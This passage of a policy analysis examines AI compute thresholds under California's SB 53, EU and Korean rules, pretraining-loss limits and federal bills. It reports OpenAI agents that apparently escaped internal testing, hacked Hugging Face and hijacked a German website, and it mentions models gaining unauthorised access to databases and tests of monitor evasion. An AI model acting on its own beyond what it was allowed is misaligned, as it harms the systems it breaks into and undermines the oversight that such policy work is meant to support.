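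Wiener is probably right that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, provided the models were large enough. It would have made developers report incidents that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, plus a cost condition. If the threshold had exempted OpenAI from SB 53, SB 1047 would have missed the incident too. His claim therefore only makes sense if SB 53's reporting rules were at fault.

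Others make broader claims for the vetoed bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who also criticised OpenAI's reading of its own framework, thinks that with it California could by now have mandatory audits and a duty on companies to prevent such losses of control. No one knows whether an auditor would have found the flaw that let the agents out. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by roughly two years. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

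### The lawsuit and the state's new proposals

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't need a report under SB 53 to act. His office opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, also describes a case about inadequate safeguards, and neither article presents it as a case about a missing report.

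A wider reporting duty might have added little in this case. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI acknowledged its part days later, about as fast as a 15-day deadline would have required. The duty would have mattered more for an attack in May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of that attack from Reuters months later, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover it either. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but a company that said nothing would not have broken any reporting rule.

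A week before the suit, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, in which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues advise California on putting SB 53 into practice. They treat which companies the law should cover as an open question. They expect this early choice to shape the state's handling of AI risk for years, along with choices about how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also say California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and mention models that have gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

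That is a more cautious conclusion than Wiener's. The authors see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, so exposing a gap in its first year is partly what it was meant to do. But it can't collect evidence about incidents that nobody is required to report. Several people connected with the report now work for organisations with a stake in this question. One author has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and had earlier argued for triggers based on the company, has joined OpenAI.

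On 18 November, Newsom's administration went further and announced recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards, which companies have so far written for themselves (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Hashim, Irwin and Ford called the proposals "sweeping" in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

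The legislature has not enacted these recommendations. They address the weakness that the July incident exposed, because a rule that begins at release would have come too late for the unreleased model. One federal proposal has the same problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That approval would not by itself stop a model from breaking out of an internal test months earlier.

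### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", in McCandlish's words. Many took considerably less. The argument about the number had previously lacked a statement from a leading developer about its own training compute. The disclosure was almost an aside, as Kaplan was mainly responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to pace development by limits on pretraining loss.

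McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN noted on LessWrong. The legal count under SB 53 includes those stages too, so the two are roughly comparable.

Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model. Anthropic therefore didn't owe California a transparency report for most of the models it released in 2026, however capable they were. If a Claude model trained with 5×10^25 operations escaped the company's control and killed somebody, Anthropic would apparently have no duty to report it under the act, because the act's definition of a critical safety incident covers only frontier models.

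The company-wide duties do apply to Anthropic, because "most" implies that at least one of its models was larger. Anthropic also publishes safety reports for models that the act doesn't cover. The disclosure shows a gap in what the law requires, but not whether Anthropic has exploited it.

### What the disclosure leaves out

Anthropic did not say which models were below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 are among them, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 are above it. If Nesov is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's most capable models but misses the tier just beneath them. That would be adequate if the law is meant to cover only frontier models, but not if it is meant to cover every dangerous model.

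Anthropic has given no distribution of the models' training compute, so we also do not know how far below the threshold they were. A model trained with 9×10^25 operations and one trained with 9×10^24 could both be described as using "less" or "considerably less", but a threshold of 10^25 would cover only the larger one. The case for lowering the threshold therefore depends on how far below it the models were.

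Anthropic's statement also leaves unclear how it counts training compute for a model built from an earlier one. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep training existing models and release the results as new versions. Suppose a company trains a first version with 6×10^25 operations, then adds 2.5×10^25 for a second version and the same again for a third. The third version's cumulative total is 1.1×10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, but all three versions fall below it if only the new training is counted each time. SB 53 requires the cumulative count, and Anthropic may well have used it.

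Outsiders can easily get these figures wrong. Nesov first guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations, done in an 8-bit number format on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to the equivalent of 25,000 chips using a 16-bit format, in which each chip does about half as many operations per second. Each change halved the estimate, bringing it to about 7.5×10^25 operations. Both guesses were compatible with what the public knew about the models, but only the first would have put the models above SB 53's threshold.

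The act also counts operations regardless of their precision. A developer that trains in the 8-bit format reaches 10^26 in about half the time on the same chips, even if its model is no better.

The biggest unknown is whether other developers' models also fall below 10^26 operations. McCandlish said Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, rivals' equally capable models would more often exceed 10^26, and the law would cover them but not Claude. The estimates for xAI's Grok models, at several times 10^26, are consistent with this. But xAI's compute use in 2025 is weak evidence of how much OpenAI or Google used in 2026.

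Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the claim, and the company has an interest in being thought efficient. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against competitors, and the disclosure supports a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. The claim is probably true, though a table of supporting data would make it easier to check.

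The LessWrong post on the disclosure called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large-scale compute. Nesov was less alarmed. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations and Anthropic's newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer using them would still need about 10^26 to match it. The American threshold would roughly cover such a model, but one more improvement in efficiency would take the requirement below it.

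### The argument over 10^25

McCandlish said that Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. David Sacks, the technology investor whom President Trump made his AI adviser in 2025, objects that 10^25 is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller companies.

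A hundred times 10^25 is 10^27 operations. The table compares that with the best available figures, most of which are estimates or guesses.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026, by Anthropic's account | Under 10^26 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5, estimated by Epoch AI | About 10^26 | About 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.0, assumed by Nesov | 3×10^26 | 30 |
| Grok 4, estimated by Epoch AI | 5×10^26 | 50 |
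| Anthropic's next very large model, guessed by Nesov | 1.5×10^27 | 150 |

Sacks's figure is too high for any released model in the table. For most of the Claude models of 2026 the true multiple is less than ten, and some of those models advanced the frontier. His figure would be closer if he meant only the largest training runs, and he may be right about those of 2027. Some company may also have already trained a model with 10^27 operations without disclosing it.

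If Sacks was wrong, the mistake was easy to make. Had the earlier growth trend continued, the largest training runs would have passed 10^27 by mid-2026, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models.

His point about smaller companies deserves more sympathy. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $12.5 million at the 2024 prices used earlier, which plenty of startups can raise. Complying with all of SB 53's duties might cost around $3 million a year, assuming ten extra staff as before. That would add 24 per cent to the training costs of a company that trains one 10^25 model a year, compared with between 2 and 3 per cent for a company that trains one 10^26 model a year.

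Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers. If "large" keeps its meaning from SB 53, it covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Three million dollars is less than 0.6 per cent of such a company's revenue. Under that definition, the proposal would require nothing extra of a startup with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 10^25 operations.

Whether Sacks's objection holds depends largely on how legislators draft the change. SB 53's lighter duties apply to every frontier developer regardless of revenue. If legislators replaced 10^26 with 10^25 throughout the law, small companies would take on those duties and Sacks would have a point, though the duties cost little to meet. If the lower number applied only to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, his objection would mostly fail.

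A few companies might still feel unfairly treated. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a laboratory of thirty people that belonged to a profitable retailer would count as large. So would a telecoms company that trained one middling model for its own call centres. Both would be minor AI developers despite their revenue, and with a threshold of 10^25 operations, more companies like them would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks that their models probably don't pose.

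A lower threshold should cover few additional large developers. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 53 models will lie between the two thresholds at the end of 2026. Several will share a developer, and some of those developers already have a larger model or have too little revenue to count as large. Companies that offer models above 10^25 in Europe already have safety duties there and can reuse part of that work.

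McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and that the company considers this reasonable. The reasoning holds if Anthropic really is more efficient. Suppose Anthropic needs 5×10^25 operations to build a model that takes a rival 2×10^26. The current threshold covers only the rival's model, but lowering it to 10^25 would cover Anthropic's too. Because Anthropic already has company-wide duties, it would have to do little more than file a report for each additional model. A large company new to the law would have to build the whole compliance system from scratch, so Anthropic could have more models affected and still bear less of the burden.

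The strongest objection to the 10^25 threshold, which Sacks doesn't raise, is Anthropic's argument that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into better methods. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run. A lower threshold would cover many of the models that the present one misses, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, those gains would offset a tenfold cut in about fifteen months.

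## Whether the number can be kept up to date

Critics of compute thresholds say that any fixed number goes out of date, and defenders reply that the number can be changed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that every threshold come with "a mechanism for updating" it, and most of the governments that adopted a threshold included such a mechanism. But as of early December 2026, none of them appears to have changed its number.

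### Who can change it

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a regulation that the EU's legislators authorise it to write to adjust the details of a law they have already passed. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to do this when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

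The Commission first consults experts from the member states. Once it adopts the delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a way to revise thresholds quickly without full parliamentary approval. That is right, although Parliament can still block a change.

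If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after six months of scrutiny developers need only about 40% as much compute for the same capability. Preparing the act also takes time, so a revision might take most of a year. The Commission could still roughly keep pace if it began a new revision each time it finished one.

The European Commission can act faster on a single model, but only once somebody has noticed it. It can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months later.

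California's SB 53 gives no official the power to change its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law covered it, how simple the test would be, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. An operation count does better than a capability test on all three, so the department is more likely to recommend a different number than a different kind of trigger.

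The legislature would then have to pass a bill. If the department recommended 10^25 this month, legislators could vote on it by September 2027, and the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the number itself.

Executive Order 14110 gave the US Commerce Secretary the most freedom. After consulting a few other departments, the Secretary was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, without a vote in Congress.

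South Korea's government can also change the number without its legislature, because the number is set in a decree. The science ministry publishes a draft and takes comments, the cabinet approves the final text, and the President signs it. The original decree went from a published draft in November 2025 to law in January 2026, so a revision could take as little as two or three months.

### What governments have done so far

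The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security came closest to revising the number in September 2024, when it proposed a rule on quarterly reports. The proposal kept the order's threshold of 10^26 for models but left out the lower one for biological models. It also raised the network speed at which a computing cluster would count, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Both changes would have narrowed the reporting duty. The bureau never finalized the rule, and the power to update the number ended with the order.

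The EU still uses the threshold that negotiators agreed on in December 2023. Korea's hasn't changed since the decree took effect, and California's first review is due in less than four weeks.

Slow procedures explain California's inaction so far, but not Europe's or Korea's. The same American bureau dropped its connection-speed test for chips a year after introducing it, once Nvidia had designed a chip, the A800, to get around it. But anyone could see the problem from the A800's specifications, whereas companies mostly keep training compute private. The bureau also knew which way to change its rule, while AI regulators hear from some experts that they should raise the threshold and from others that they should lower it. Leaving the number alone is easy to defend when the advice conflicts, which is probably much of the reason nobody has changed a threshold.

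Korea's ministry has even less reason to act, because it thinks no existing model meets its criteria and spent its first year postponing most enforcement.

Opponents of a lower threshold seem to expect that no one would raise it as computing got cheaper. In October 2026 David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that set the threshold at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A run of 10^25 operations cost about $12.5 million at 2024 prices, and would cost about $1.7 million by 2030 if the price of computing kept halving every 2.1 years. Sacks may be exaggerating how many companies would train such models, but his assumption that the number would stay fixed is reasonable, and American banking law offers a fifty-year example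 of such inertia.

### Fifty years at $10,000

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes financial institutions report large cash transactions, to help the government find tax evasion and money laundering. Congress left the amount to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in 1972. Consumer prices rose about 7.3-fold between then and 2023, so a threshold that kept up with inflation would have reached about $73,000.

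The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in December 2024 that with that adjustment, institutions would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer reports in every year since 2014. They filed about 20.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, more than 18 million of them only because the threshold had not been adjusted.

The Treasury could have raised the threshold at any time, but it had little reason to, because its investigators receive the reports while banks pay to prepare them. In March 2025, when it wanted more information, it ordered money-transfer businesses in 30 postal codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It later raised that figure to $1,000. At the end of 2025 the national threshold was still $10,000, and Congress had bills pending that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years.

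AI thresholds go out of date much faster than the Treasury's number did. Inflation took 51 years to cut that number's real value 7.3-fold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor in about thirteen months.

Inflation brought transactions of ever smaller real value under the banking rule, so the Treasury got more reports without changing its threshold. But better training methods let developers build capable models with less compute, so an AI regulator that leaves its threshold alone will miss some of the models it most wants to know about. That gives it a motive to lower the threshold, whereas the Treasury had no such motive to raise its own. Growing training budgets have the opposite effect and bring more models under the rule, and a regulator that receives a steady supply of reports may not notice which ones are missing.

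### Thresholds that adjust themselves

If officials are unlikely to revise the number, legislators can write a rule that updates it automatically. They could define the threshold relative to the largest existing model, for example at a tenth of that model's training compute.

Suppose the largest model was trained with 5×10^26 operations, which puts the threshold at a tenth of that, 5×10^25. Another company's model, which can guide an amateur through making a bioweapon, was trained with 10^26 operations, so the law covers it. The largest training runs then grow fivefold a year, as they did for several years, while efficiency improves sixfold.

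| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 5×10^26 | 2.5×10^27 | 1.25×10^28 |
| Relative threshold, a tenth of the largest | 5×10^25 | 2.5×10^26 | 1.25×10^27 |
| Scheduled threshold, divided by six each year | 5×10^25 | 8.3×10^24 | 1.4×10^24 |
| Compute needed to match the bioweapon model | 10^26 | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |

The relative threshold passes 10^26 after about five months, and the law no longer covers the bioweapon model. The model is as dangerous as before, and is exempt only because somebody else has built a bigger one. After two years, a newcomer could match the bioweapon model using about 1/450 of the threshold compute. If the threshold had stayed at 5×10^25, the newcomer would need 1/18 of it, so for this purpose the automatic update is worse than no update.

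Legislators could add a rule that a model stays covered once the law has applied to it. That would keep the original bioweapon model covered, but not cheaper models that imitate it.

A relative threshold suits a law whose purpose is to examine whatever is new. It keeps the number of covered models manageable, as Hooker's percentile rule would. But a developer could tell whether the law covered its run only if it knew the size of its competitors' largest runs, which they guard closely. The developer might start an exempt run and discover halfway through that it had duties, or the reverse. Growth in the largest runs can also stall, as it apparently did between July 2025 and September 2026, and the threshold would then stop rising too.

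The law could instead lower the number on a schedule. In the table, dividing it by six each year keeps it at half of what the bioweapon model requires. Developers could look up next year's figure today, and no official would have to update the number.

The schedule works only if legislators correctly guess how fast efficiency will improve. If it improved threefold a year, matching the model after two years would take 1.1×10^25 operations, and the scheduled threshold would be one-eighth of what it needed to be. If it improved tenfold a year, matching the model would take 10^24 operations, and the law would not cover the new system. Even a correct schedule soon covers training runs that cost less than $2 million at 2024 prices, which many universities and small companies can afford. Eventually legislators would have to stop the schedule or accept a law that covers much of the field.

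Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest updating the threshold based on measured progress instead of a guess. Regulators would give models a broad set of tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If the record for some score fell from 10^26 operations to 4×10^25, for instance, the threshold could fall by the same factor of 2.5. The tests would only calibrate the threshold, so a developer could still tell before training whether a model would exceed it. However, regulators would need reliable compute figures for the record-setting models, and a developer that trained its model specifically for the tests could lower everyone's threshold without any real advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They also want to use the threshold to stop large training runs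 altogether, so setting it too low would burden developers far more than if it only triggered paperwork.

None of these designs changes what the law counts. Developers can still get better models from the same total compute by using more of it for the kinds of training that, according to Epoch AI, add more capability per operation.

Adding a second condition to the compute threshold makes a wrong number less harmful, but how much less depends on whether the law joins the two with "and" or "or". California's revenue condition, joined with "and", would let legislators set a low compute number without burdening startups, so they would seldom need to raise it. But it can't extend the law to a model that falls below the compute threshold. Europe's rule works as an "or" because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, so a dangerous model can be covered even if the number is too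 high. The Commission has apparently never done this, which leaves the European rule in practice about as dependent on its number as California's.

An out-of-date number does the least harm in the filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, where crossing a compute threshold triggers tests. If the threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model only has to have it tested.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

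In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text at the end of the first stage of training, as a closer measure of what the model has learned. He published this figure for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example was a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

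Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, a loss of 0.70 means the model's average uncertainty is about the same as that of a choice between two equally likely tokens, since e^0.70 is about 2.

A loss limit addresses one reason compute thresholds go out of date. If a new method reaches a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the model may fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations but still reach a loss limit of 0.70. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentator from METR calls the measure "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers can also use scaling laws to predict roughly what loss a planned run will reach,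 so they would have some warning before reaching the limit.

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he argued that loss would make a poor limit, mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning or anything else that happens after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures below, which combine OpenAI's loss measurements with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many tests.

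| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

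He also worries that a company that couldn't improve its pretraining might respond by putting a smaller pretrained model through much heavier reinforcement learning, which could make the model less safe. The companies' numbers also aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units.

One problem with units is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token without adjusting for this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are.

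The objection that the number can't be kept up to date is the easiest to answer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily score every company's models on one shared dataset. They worry more about cheating. For example, a developer could train a model never to produce the letter Z, which would make it infinitely bad at predicting ordinary text but leave it extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies would also keep inventing better training methods that the limit stopped them from using, and could advance very quickly if somebody lifted or broke it. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because it would delay progress and developers could improve the standard later.

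Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap on pretraining loss might slow progress. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the best closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

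OpenAI's history suggests that a loss limit can become outdated as badly as a compute threshold. Mowshowitz points out that the company's published loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have affected GPT-4.5 and few other OpenAI models until late 2025, even as the company's models became far more capable. Pretraining has since begun to improve again, so a loss limit would probably restrict developers more now than it would have then.

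Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would have caught o3, but a developer can take most of them only once the model exists. Pachocki's scheme for a loss limit still depends on somebody being willing to set each successive limit and decide whether developers have reached the milestone, and Larsen and colleagues note that he doesn't say who would do this.

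### The federal proposals of late 2026

Three proposals in Congress would give more of these decisions to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would impose more duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors say it targets the largest developers and the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

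Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, release would trigger the requirement for government approval. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the bill targets the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require government testing before a company deploys a model internally or to the public, so the duty can start earlier than under MONITOR.

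Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals by their powers and timetables, and use only general terms, such as "advanced AI", for the systems covered. A definition that general can't go out of date, but a company can't use it to calculate whether the rules apply. Someone will have to turn it into a test, and if that test is an operation count, the regulator will have the same problem as the Commission.

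The SAFE AI Act contains one power that depends less on a fixed level. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies specify and observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. A yearly limit on capability growth would still apply after models passed a particular level, but officials would need a capability scale that still worked for models well beyond today's.

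Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, developers would by then need about a fifteenth of the compute to reach the same capability. A threshold of 10^26 written into the bill today would therefore be as lenient when it took effect as a threshold of 1.5×10^27 would be now.
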